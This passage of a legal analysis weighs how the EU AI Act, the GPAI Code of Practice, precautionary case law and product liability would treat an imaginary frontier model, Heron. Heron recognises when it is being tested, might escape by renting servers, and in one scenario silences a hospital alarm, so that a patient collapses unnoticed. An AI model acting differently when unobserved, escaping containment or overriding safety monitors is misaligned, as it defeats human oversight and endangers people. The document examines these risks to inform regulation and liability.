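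Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model like Heron, but excuses a signatory that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody suitable. The signatory must explain this in its Model Report and take the added uncertainty into account in its acceptance determination. The Code does not specify how much weight the lack of an external evaluation should carry. A signatory could plausibly need the exemption, because evaluators must have real expertise in the risk and no financial dependence on the provider. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is about a workshop the AI Office held on what to expect of these evaluators.

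Some developers' frameworks also contain "marginal-risk clauses", which typically let a developer relax a safeguard if a rival has already released a similarly dangerous model without it. The signatories discussed these clauses with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office holds that developers may use them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules of evidence and procedure.

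### Where strict and lenient readers part

Two careful readers of the Code could agree on all the facts about Heron and still disagree about its release.

| Step | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The clean runs are weak evidence, to combine with the rest | The clean runs reveal little about real use, so the provider has not finished evaluating |
| Risk estimate | "Unlikely", on all the evidence together | No estimate that the evidence supports |
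| Safety margin | Raise the estimate to "possible" and add safeguards to match | No margin is wide enough, because nobody knows how large the error could be |
| No outside evaluator | One more uncertainty to count | A further reason to wait |
| Determination | Acceptable, with monitoring and vetted customers | None yet |
| Decision | Release in stages | Hold Heron back until better tests or safeguards exist |

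The two readers disagree about what it takes to "determine" that a risk is acceptable. The lenient reader thinks a provider does so by making a reasoned judgement on the best available evidence, while the strict reader thinks the evidence must support the conclusion.

### The case for the lenient reading

Uncertainty cannot by itself forbid a release, because safety margins exist to deal with uncertainty and would be unnecessary if it did. A signatory without external evaluators may still go ahead if it accounts for the added uncertainty. Measure 7.2 also requires every signatory to list the conditions under which its justification would fail, which makes sense only if a justification can be good enough without being certain. The precautionary recital shows that the drafters foresaw incomplete assessments, yet they did not ban release in such cases. The word "acceptable" also implies that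 some risk remains.

The second argument is proportionality. Article 56 of the Act requires a code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, and EU law in general does not allow authorities to impose heavier burdens than necessary. A complete ban on releasing Heron would be hard to defend if a limited release to vetted customers were nearly as safe. Measure 4.2 mentions restricting a model as well as withholding it, and adds "as necessary".

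An old legal maxim holds that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. No laboratory can yet prove that a model which recognises tests will behave equally well outside them. If the Code demanded such proof, it would in effect ban highly autonomous models until that proof became possible, and the legislators never announced such a moratorium. The Code's stated objectives include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and supporting innovation. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as already going "far beyond current industry practices", so it would be surprising if the companies had also agreed to an unwritten halt.

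The drafters also left the criteria to providers instead of setting a maximum probability of catastrophe. They accepted that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". They did not exclude the benefits of a model from the decision either, since the determination must take into account "at least" the information about risk. If Heron would let understaffed hospitals repair security flaws in hours instead of months, keeping it off the market also leaves patients exposed to attacks.

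### The case for the strict reading

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed "only" if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to justify how its criteria "ensure" acceptable risk. If it has not yet determined that the risks are acceptable, it must "ensure" that they are, and will remain so, before it goes ahead. A provider that writes "we could not tell, but we think Heron is probably fine" has not ensured this. The strict reader can also point out that Measure 4.2 groups the undecided provider with the one that has found a danger, which would be pointless if a provider could always turn indecision into a positive determination by calling it a judgement.

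The Code makes a supported finding that the risk is acceptable a condition of release, but it never obliges anyone to prove that Heron is safe. The maxim about impossibility therefore does not apply, because a provider that cannot support the finding can always wait, though waiting may be expensive.

The safety margin also gives some support to the strict reading, because a margin gives assurance only when it is added to something known. An engineer can build a lift to hold twice its rated load because she knows how strong the cable is. The Code's list of uncertainties includes subverted safeguards and tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and Heron's recognition of tests raises both concerns. Appendix 1.3 also lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated among the sources of systemic risk, so Heron's provider has to treat that ability as a danger as well as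 a flaw in the evidence.

The strict reader can also cite Appendix 3.1, which requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Heron's 4,500 recognised runs may be a proxy only for its behaviour in tests. The lenient reader can reply that the glossary allows a signatory to show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. But documenting the difference does not remove it, so it seems odd to accept the documentation as proof of external validity.

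The best argument for the strict reading is the Code's purpose. Another recital provides that signatories will interpret every Measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and calls this "particularly important" because AI develops so fast. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) takes a similar approach to Commitment 8, which concerns who in a company answers for risk. It considers the wording, context and purpose, together with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. On the lenient reading, Measure 4.2 would have little effect on the most worrying models, because a provider could sell a model that hid its misbehaviour in tests but not one that misbehaved openly. A provider could even improve its position by learning less. If it stopped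 reading Heron's reasoning, it would lose 4,500 warnings and keep 6,000 clean runs.

### What the provider could do

The strict reader is right about Heron as it stands. A signatory may proceed despite uncertainty, as the lenient reader argues, but only with a positive case for release that does not depend on the evidence in doubt. Heron's provider can test its case by leaving out the 6,000 runs. Little then remains to support releasing a model that can rent servers and move freely around the internet. Monitoring and staged release help only if Heron behaves the same when it suspects that someone is watching, and the provider doesn't know whether it does.

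But the provider can change what it releases. It could offer Heron only inside customers' own networks, without internet access or the ability to create accounts, and with an off switch that Heron cannot reach. It could then claim that Heron cannot escape, and test the barriers by having security experts attack them and by instructing Heron to escape. Heron might not try its hardest, but that would not affect the experts' results. A strict reader could accept a release on those terms if the barriers held, and the hospitals would still get much of the benefit.

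The provider must also assess the unrestricted Heron that its own engineers use, because the Code's glossary generally counts all the versions of a model that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. Taken literally, the strict reading would forbid the engineers to use it even for building better tests, because Measure 4.2 covers development too. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since the same Measure requires another round of analysis, which the provider cannot do without running the model. A sensible solution is to treat contained research as a separate use and decide whether its own risk is acceptable. That decision needs real scrutiny after the summer's break-ins during evaluations.

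### A provider that has not signed

Only the Act applies to a provider that has not signed the Code. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, but sets no acceptance criteria, no safety margin and no rule against proceeding. By contrast, Article 9, which governs high-risk systems such as school-admissions software, requires measures that bring the remaining risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The legislators knew how to write an outcome standard, but they did not expressly write one for frontier models.

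A recital also suggests that Article 55 mainly requires effort. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it says that if a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", the provider should track and report the incident. So a provider may have met its duty even if its model causes a serious incident, but the recital does not imply that any effort is enough.

On a stricter view, "possible" systemic risks include dangers that nobody has demonstrated. Recital 110 mentions problems of control over models that do not follow human intentions, so a provider that has not signed the Code would still have to assess Heron for loss of control. Mitigating a risk means lowering it, and a provider that does not know whether its safeguards work cannot show that it has done so. In some cases, restricting the release may be the only measure known to work. Proportionality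 also supports the stricter view, because it requires more of a provider as the possible harm gets worse.

Article 55(1)(b) seems best read as requiring serious measures in proportion to the danger, but not a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that has not signed the Code could then probably release Heron to vetted customers under close monitoring, while a signatory could not if the AI Office read Measure 4.2 strictly. That result is awkward because it gives cautious companies a reason not to sign. This reading also limits what the AI Office can do about a signatory that ignores Measure 4.2, because a fine requires a breach of the Act, not just of the Code.

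In practice the gap may be smaller, because officials who know the Code well will probably use the Commission's information requests to ask a provider that has not signed it why it thinks Heron's risk is acceptable. The law gives them room to do so. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible and uncertain category, rather than resolving it.

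The Commission would find it harder to act if the provider said only that nobody knows whether the risk is acceptable. It can demand new safeguards only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and Heron would probably recognise the Commission's tests as well. The Commission might instead restrict or withdraw the model, since that power has no such express condition. It would still have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, and the provider would answer that doubt alone does not make it so.

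## How has the law treated other hazards that the best science could not rule out?

A provider that tells the Commission that doubt alone cannot justify a restriction is making an old argument. Companies and campaigners have gone to court over reactors, fishing licences and antibiotics whose dangers scientists could neither prove nor rule out. Judges in Germany, Luxembourg and Washington had to decide who bears the consequences of that doubt, and they did not all reach the same answer.

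### A reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 German officials granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder can produce more nuclear fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

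The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", the strictest of the German standards. In 1978 the judges upheld this open wording and explained that the authority must refuse a licence if the latest knowledge shows that a precaution is necessary but nobody can build it yet. For example, if physicists conclude that a breeder reactor needs a vessel able to contain an explosion of a certain size, and no steelmaker can produce one, the operator cannot get a licence by buying the strongest vessel on the market.

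But the judges did not demand absolute safety. They wrote that requiring it would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost every official approval of technology. Assessments based on "practical reason" have to be enough, and all citizens must bear the remaining uncertainties, which German lawyers call residual risk.

The Court held that the accepted probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still as the consequences become more serious. In *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the legal scholar Marburger (1981) similarly makes the size of a technical risk depend on the probability and extent of the damage. If the two factors are simply multiplied, an accident that would kill 100,000 people has to be a thousand times less likely than one that would kill 100 to count as an equal risk. The Court went further than equal risk by also holding the authorities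 to the best possible protection, so an operator could not stop at a target figure if it could easily do better.

Officials decide in each case whether operators must guard against a hazard or may treat it as a residual risk, and judges review that decision only to a limited extent. The German Federal Administrative Court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) concerned the dismantling of Isar 1, a closed reactor in Bavaria. An environmental association complained that the authority had not dealt properly with the danger of terrorists crashing an aircraft into new storage areas for low- and medium-level waste. In 2012 the same court had ruled that operators had to guard against a deliberate crash. For the waste areas, it accepted that the danger was a residual risk, because they contained little that could do harm and had little symbolic value as a target.

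The Constitutional Court applied its Kalkar approach again in 2010, to a claim that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might destroy the earth. *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten, 2012) reports that the Court held that current scientific knowledge must completely rule out a disaster "of apocalyptic magnitude". The complaint still failed, because the judges wanted a coherent scientific account of how the disaster could happen and did not accept the size of the feared harm as a substitute.

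What counts as acceptable residual risk can also change. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany's parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the country's reactors in stages. A government ethics commission had argued that the risks had not changed but that people saw them differently because such an accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Kersten finds it paradoxical that parliament considered the reactors too dangerous to keep, yet acceptable for another ten years. His account suggests that science informs the threshold of practical reason, but politicians decide where it lies. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), from the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, quotes the Kalkar passage on practical reason against the phase-out, arguing that Germany may not ban nuclear power arbitrarily.

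Rybski, another legal scholar, notes that the Constitutional Court has applied the concept of residual risk consistently, although the concept is controversial. The farmer might reasonably ask why he should bear a risk for somebody else's power station. In his case the question never became pressing, because the Kalkar reactor was completed but never went into operation.

### Cockles in the Wadden Sea

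The Wadden Sea is a shallow tidal sea on the Dutch, German and Danish coasts, where large numbers of birds feed. Every year the Dutch government licensed a cooperative to fish there for cockles with machines. Two conservation associations challenged the licences for 1999 and 2000, arguing that the machines permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant harm. The government had also closed some areas for good, and in years of scarcity it reserved enough food to meet 60% of the birds' needs.

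The EU's Habitats Directive, which protects important natural sites, allows national authorities to agree to a project only once they have established that it will not harm the site's "integrity". In *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually known as *Waddenzee*, the European Court of Justice held that the authority must have the project assessed unless objective information excludes a significant effect on the site. The assessment must use the best scientific knowledge to identify every aspect of the project that could, alone or combined with other projects, harm the site's conservation objectives. The authority may then approve the project only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that the site will be unharmed.

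The judges relied on the Directive's wording and purpose. They held that the precautionary principle is part of the test for approval and that a less strict test would not protect the sites as effectively.

In the terms used earlier for bench saws, "best scientific knowledge" is a method standard and the absence of reasonable doubt is an outcome standard. A fishery can commission the best study any marine biologist knows how to carry out and still be refused if the results are inconclusive. Because the doubt must be reasonable, an opponent cannot block a project with a fanciful theory, but the lack of clear proof of harm did not help the cooperative.

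The Dutch government argued that the fishery was not a new project because it had continued for years without becoming more intensive. The Court disagreed because each annual licence required a fresh assessment of whether and where fishing could take place. The Code of Practice is more lenient, letting developers skip part of the process for a model that counts as "similarly safe" to an older one.

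As an exception, the Directive lets a state approve a harmful project for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" if no alternative exists, but the state must then compensate for the damage to the network of protected sites. For the most valuable sites, it may rely only on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless the Commission has given an opinion on other reasons. A project can therefore be important enough to go ahead despite doubt about its harm, but the developer's inability to remove that doubt is not a reason to approve it.

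### An antibiotic in animal feed

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), decided two years before *Waddenzee*, concerned a company's challenge to an EU ban, whereas *Waddenzee* concerned whether a public authority could permit an activity.

Pfizer was the only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, weakening related medicines that hospitals needed. Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. But that December the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, invoked the precautionary principle and withdrew the additive's authorisation under the EU's rules on feed additives.

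The EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that authorities facing scientific uncertainty may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. The data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion, and the authorities must show that their scientific assessment was as thorough as the circumstances allowed. They also cannot insist on "zero risk", because nobody can prove that an additive will never do any harm.

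The Court held that scientists assess a danger and politicians decide how much of it to accept. The Council could depart from its committee's opinion because scientists have no democratic mandate, but its reasons had to meet at least the same scientific standard as the opinion. The Court also considered the cost of the ban, and noted that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, even if meat became more expensive.

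Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar position in 2002, in a case about electromagnetic fields from mobile phone networks. It reaffirmed the state's duty to protect life and health but rejected a duty to take precautions against "purely hypothetical" dangers, according to *Ursprung, Entwicklung und Definition des Vorsorgeprinzips*, published by the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

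Critics of the precautionary principle have feared that it would lead to hesitation and timidity, according to *Die Entwicklung des Vorsorgeprinzips im Europarecht* (2006), while others have praised it as modern and forward-looking. *Pfizer* meets part of the criticism by requiring evidence before a ban. *Das Vorsorgeprinzip im europäischen und deutschen Umweltrecht* (2006) takes a position close to the Court's, arguing that incomplete knowledge justifies neither refusing a new technology nor omitting precautions.

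### Cost and American reactors

*Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987) was about cost rather than proof. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, adopted a rule on "backfits", the changes it orders to plants it has already approved. The rule allowed a backfit only if it substantially increased safety and its benefits justified its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, objected that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow the NRC to weigh basic safety against cost.

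The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Act has two levels of protection. One section requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces that level. Another section allows the NRC to reduce danger further, and it may consider cost when it does so. The court struck down the rule because its wording confused the two levels.

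If a nuclear plant needs a second emergency pump to reach adequate protection, its owner must install the pump even if the expense forces the plant to close. But if the plant already provides adequate protection, and an $80 million filter would remove a tenth of the small remaining risk, the NRC may decide that the filter is not worth the money.

The judges added that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. They left the NRC to decide what is adequate, case by case and largely by engineering judgement. This is a weakness, because a regulator worried about expense could set a low standard without mentioning money. The NRC rewrote its rule to keep cost out of decisions about what is adequate, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

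### Who benefits from doubt

| Ruling | Who has to prove what | Does technical impossibility excuse? | Residual risk tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar (1978) | The operator must satisfy the licensing authority that it has taken every necessary precaution | No. If nobody can build a necessary precaution, there is no licence | Uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason |
| Pfizer (2002) | The authority must show that scientific data adequately support the suspected risk | It does not protect the producer. The authority may act although science cannot yet prove the harm | More than zero, at a level that politicians choose |
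| Waddenzee (2004) | The authority must be certain that the site will be unharmed, so doubt counts against the applicant | No. The only way round the doubt is an overriding public interest | Only what leaves no reasonable scientific doubt |
| Union of Concerned Scientists (1987) | The applicant for a licence must show adequate protection. The NRC must justify changes it orders later | Not below the floor. Above it, the NRC may weigh cost | Whatever is compatible with adequate protection |

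The strictest of these tests protects birds and mudflats, while the judges in the two nuclear cases expected the public to live with some remaining danger. The wording of the laws helps explain this difference, which the size of the hazard cannot. The Habitats Directive requires certainty that a site will be unharmed, whereas the two nuclear statutes require necessary precautions and adequate protection. The West German parliament had also decided to promote nuclear power, and the Constitutional Court declined to replace that political choice with its own.

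The most important difference between *Waddenzee* and *Pfizer* is who has to act. If the best available study of an activity leaves scientists evenly divided, an authority deciding whether to permit it under the Habitats Directive must refuse, as *Waddenzee* requires. Under *Pfizer*, an authority that wants to ban a product already on the market must show that its suspicion has adequate scientific support, although a serious and well-argued division among scientists may be enough.

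### A market without a licence

The AI Act does not require a licence for a frontier model. A provider notifies the Commission that its model belongs in the systemic-risk category, and the AI Office may not see a signatory's Model Report until the day of release. A German reactor stayed shut while officials were undecided about it, whereas customers can keep using Heron, the imaginary model that runs computer systems for days on its own, even if EU officials are undecided.

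When the Commission considers restricting a model, it is in much the same position as the Council in *Pfizer*. It would probably have enough evidence to restrict Heron. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised its tests, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break out of an evaluation. Nobody has seen Heron escape, but the Council did not have to show that virginiamycin had already made a hospital's medicines useless. However, the Commission could not ban Heron on the theory that it secretly knows how to build a new pathogen if the model had shown no such knowledge in any relevant test and nobody could explain how it might have hidden it.

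*Pfizer* is only a partial guide, because the Council was legislating and had wide discretion. An order against a single provider would also have to satisfy the conditions in the AI Act, and a court might examine the facts more closely.

For signatories of the Code of Practice, *Waddenzee* is the nearer comparison. The Code lets them proceed "only if" they have determined that the risks are acceptable, much as the Habitats Directive lets authorities approve a project "only after" they have ascertained that it is harmless. This similarity supports a strict reading of the Code insofar as unresolved doubt should count against whoever wants to go ahead. It does not support requiring near-certainty, because "acceptable" allows some risk and the Directive's wording allows very little. Signatories also judge the risks themselves, whereas the cockle fishermen had to convince the Dutch government.

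The German judges in Kalkar saw nothing absurd in a safety standard that no operator could yet meet. Their decision answers the claim that such a standard would be irrational because nobody is obliged to do the impossible, but it does not show that the AI Act contains one. The statute they applied demanded every necessary precaution, and Article 55 of the AI Act has no such wording.

A provider would misuse the other half of the judgment, on the burdens that all citizens must bear, by relying on it for Heron. The Court allowed people to be exposed only to the risk that remains after an operator has taken the precautions that science considers necessary, and only where practical reason regards the danger as excluded. Whether Heron behaves safely when it detects no monitoring is the main question about the model, so that uncertainty can hardly count as a remaining risk. The Code's recital on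 the precautionary principle supports the same conclusion, though it does not require a provider to wait.

### Where reactors and models differ

Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor accident is from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. If an emergency pump and its backup each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts. The NRC uses one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark. If the world's roughly 400 reactors were all exactly at that level, such an accident would happen about once every 25 years, and engineers can compare that figure with experience.

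Even these estimates can fail badly. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled backup generators meant to protect the plant if its other power supply failed. The problem is much worse for frontier models, because they have no long record of failures and cannot be tested part by part. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that developers use risk estimates to inform their decisions, but rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do.

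This contrast is easy to overstate, because in 1978 engineers had little experience of fast breeders either, and the Constitutional Court acknowledged that knowledge drawn from experience is only ever approximate. The court accepted that parliament had not yet examined the wider consequences partly because Kalkar was a prototype, meant to help parliament decide later about industrial use. The US Supreme Court had also accepted staged approval in 1961, when it let the government permit construction of a fast breeder in Michigan before the reactor's safety was finally settled, on the understanding that the operator would need a separate licence to run it.

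A frontier developer could copy this approach by testing Heron in a contained laboratory, then offering it to a few customers behind barriers it cannot cross, and only then considering a wider release. The AI Act does not require these stages. Many models go from the laboratory to millions of users within weeks, which is more like building a hundred breeders at once than a prototype.

The benefits differ as well. Electricity has other sources and mechanical cockle fishing is not essential, but Heron might find security flaws in hospital systems that no human team has time to look for. Someone defending its release could follow the Habitats Directive and argue that an overriding public interest justifies accepting the doubt about its safety. Under the Directive, however, that argument belongs to a separate step, and the state must first establish that there are no alternatives. A restricted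 version of Heron that repairs hospital systems without internet access would be an obvious alternative.

Competition is a harder problem. If Germany refused a reactor licence, that gave no foreign company a reason to build a less safe reactor nearby. But if one AI developer holds back a model, a less careful rival may take its customers, and the harm could reach people in the cautious developer's own country. This is a reason for regulators to apply the same rule to everyone. The AI Act can do so for every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It cannot do so for models that stay outside the EU, but fallout from foreign reactors could also cross borders.

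Finally, if customers can reach a model only through its provider's servers, the provider can switch it off within minutes, so a mistaken release is easier to correct than a mistake with a reactor. The provider cannot correct a release this way if anyone can download the model's weights, or if the model has already copied itself to another machine.

### What legal scholars say about licensing AI

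Legal scholars have mostly argued about licensing in general rather than these particular judgments. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a US agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective, as regulators already do with medicines. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, want developers in many high-risk fields to bear the burden of proof before deployment, which would move AI from the position of Pfizer's antibiotic to that of the cockle fishery. They argue that rules applying only after harm have left too many victims without a remedy.

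Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question whether licensing is technically and institutionally feasible. An agency cannot sensibly license what it does not know how to measure, and high entry costs could protect the largest companies from competition. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, which addresses high-risk systems rather than frontier models, argues that a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" is unworkable and prefers a reasonableness test that openly weighs costs and benefits.

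The objection about measurement is a good one against a licence that officials would grant whenever they found nothing wrong, because their tests might be no better than the developer's and the licence would lend official authority to an inconclusive result. It is much weaker against a licence modelled on Kalkar or *Waddenzee*, where officials must refuse if they cannot tell whether the danger is excluded. Such a regime needs less technical skill from the agency, because the applicant has to supply the evidence, but it would keep some harmless and useful models off the market until someone could show that they were harmless. Whether the added safety justifies keeping those models off the market depends on how likely a disaster is, which nobody can yet quantify.

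## Does EU product liability law excuse a defect that nobody could have found?

The AI Act lets providers release frontier models without a licence. If a model then hurts somebody, product liability law helps determine who pays.

Liability under this law is strict, so a producer must pay even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect. If a kettle's handle comes off and the water scalds a child, the manufacturer is liable even if it runs its factory well.

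Article 7(e) of the 1985 Directive, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, excuses a producer who proves that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went into circulation. This is the development risks defence.

The defence was a compromise. Work on the Directive began around 1970, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Commission's first proposal would have made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. In 1979 an EU advisory committee objected that insuring such risks would be expensive and might inhibit innovation, while the Commission warned that excluding them would make consumers "bear the risk of the unknown". The legislators included the defence but let each member state drop it. Luxembourg and Finland had done so by 2001, according to the English High Court judgment *A and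 Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), which also traces this history.

### The new Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither Directive until a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so both regimes will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, therefore falls under the 1985 Directive, at least until OpenAI changes it enough to make it a new product.

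The most important change for AI is that "product" now includes software. Lawyers had disputed whether the old Directive covered software sold without a physical object. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the new Directive also covers cloud services and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a company builds another company's defective model into its own product, an injured person can claim against both. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

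The development risks defence survives in Article 11(1)(e). But the Directive takes effect through national laws, and many member states were slow to pass theirs before the deadline of 9 December 2026. By August, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated). Baird (2026) counted twelve more states with drafts. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports, while Spain was still at an early stage that month. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person normally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

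States may still limit the defence. Under the old Directive, Spain withheld it from producers of food and medicines, and France from suppliers of products derived from the human body. Article 18 of the new Directive lets states keep such measures if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must confine it to specific categories of products, justify it by the public interest and show that it goes no further than necessary. A government could try to exclude frontier models from the defence, but would have to wait up to six months while the Commission considered the proposal.

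### Whose knowledge counts

British legislators worded the defence differently in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which freed a producer from liability if nobody could have expected "a producer of products of the same description" to discover the defect. The Commission sued the United Kingdom, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions.

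In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice dismissed the action because British courts had not yet interpreted the UK provision and could still read it in line with the Directive. But the Court held that the test is everything science and engineering had objectively established when the producer put the product into circulation, including the most advanced findings and those from other industries, rather than industry practice. A producer cannot plead its own ignorance, because the law presumes that it knows what others have discovered. The only limit the Court mentioned is that the knowledge must have been accessible at that time.

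The Court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised it on the case, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing it. But he also thought that a single accessible opinion that a product might be dangerous, even if every other scientist rejected it, made the risk foreseeable and ruled out the defence.

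This test is stricter for producers than the Code's standard for evaluations, because using the best tests does not prove that no accessible knowledge could have revealed the defect.

### Known dangers that no test could find

National courts have disagreed about whether the defence applies when a producer knows that some of its products are dangerous but has no way to tell which.

On 9 May 1995, Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled on a mineral water bottle that had exploded and injured someone. The glass had a hairline crack that the company's checks had missed, although they matched the latest state of technology and included seven inspections. Even though the crack was impossible to detect, the court rejected the development risk defence because producers had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drink could explode.

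In 1999, a court in Amsterdam heard the claim of a patient who had contracted HIV from a blood transfusion. The donor had caught the virus so recently that the screening test could not yet detect it. The blood service put the chance of this at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective, because the public was not generally aware of the risk and had a right to expect blood free of HIV. But it accepted the service's defence that no test it could practicably have used would have found the virus.

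The 2001 English judgment concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. About one bag in a hundred carried the virus. Doctors knew of the danger, but few patients did, and routine screening began only in September 1991. The National Blood Authority argued that the defence should apply if nobody could have discovered the virus in a particular bag.

Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He held that the defence concerns knowledge of the danger in general, so once accessible information has revealed the danger, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk". He held this even though the blood service had a duty to keep supplying hospitals. The claimants also argued that the service should have started testing earlier, but he held that they did not need to prove this.

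| Case | What people already knew | Could the producer have found the defect in the item? | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German water bottle (1995) | Reusable bottles of fizzy drink can explode | No, despite seven inspections | Refused |
| Dutch HIV blood (1999) | Transfusions can carry infections | No, the donor's infection was too recent | Allowed |
| Australian oysters (2000) | Oysters can carry hepatitis A | No | Allowed |
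| English hepatitis C blood (2001) | Some donated blood carries the virus | Disputed, but irrelevant to the ruling | Refused |

The Australian court applied a national statute with slightly different wording, which refers more clearly to the defect in the goods that caused the loss.

Burton's interpretation seems the better one. The defence was meant to protect producers from liability for risks nobody knew about, but on the Amsterdam view it also protects producers who sell a product they know to be dangerous. Tesauro pointed out that producers can insure against foreseeable risks, which spreads the cost among all their customers instead of leaving it with the one patient in a hundred who gets the infected bag. The Amsterdam view also has less authority, because it comes from a first-instance court, where it is unclear whether anyone argued the point. The English judgment does not bind courts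 in the EU either, but the German one comes from the highest civil court of the largest member state. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

### Two failures of one model

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that runs computer systems for days without supervision, goes on sale in the EU in January 2027. A hospital group buys it, and two patients are later hurt.

In the first failure, Heron has been running continuously for three weeks when it starts reading weights in kilograms as if they were pounds. A man who weighs 70 kilos gets the dose for someone who weighs about 32, and his infection nearly kills him. The cause is an effect of long operation on the model that no researcher had described.

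In the second, Heron silences a bedside alarm that keeps interrupting its maintenance work, and a woman collapses without anyone noticing. Heron had never interfered with monitoring in 6,000 test runs, but in 4,500 of them it had written that the situation might be a test.

Both patients had a right to expect better, so a court would probably find Heron defective in both cases. The provider has a real chance of defeating the man's claim with the defence, but it must prove that no accessible knowledge in any field would have allowed anyone to discover the fault. If his expert shows that a three-week endurance test, a familiar technique in engineering, would have exposed it, the fault was discoverable even though nobody had predicted it.

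The man's lawyer could also describe the defect more broadly and argue that everyone knows AI models make mistakes. This argument should fail, because Burton identified the defect as infection with hepatitis C, not as infection in general. If knowing that blood can carry disease were enough, a virus that scientists identify next year could never be a development risk, and the defence would protect almost nobody.

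The provider is in a much weaker position against the woman. Before Heron's release, researchers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had publicly warned about models that recognise when they are being tested. The defence fails on the German and English approach, even if no existing test could have shown what Heron would do in a hospital. On the Amsterdam approach, the lack of such a test might be enough for the defence to succeed.

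The provider could answer that Heron differs from donated blood. Everyone knew that donated blood sometimes carried hepatitis C, whereas the research on deception concerned other models. Every copy of Heron is the same, so any fault lies in its new design, and the defence was meant for newly designed products. A new drug is not a known danger just because an older drug for the same illness had side effects.

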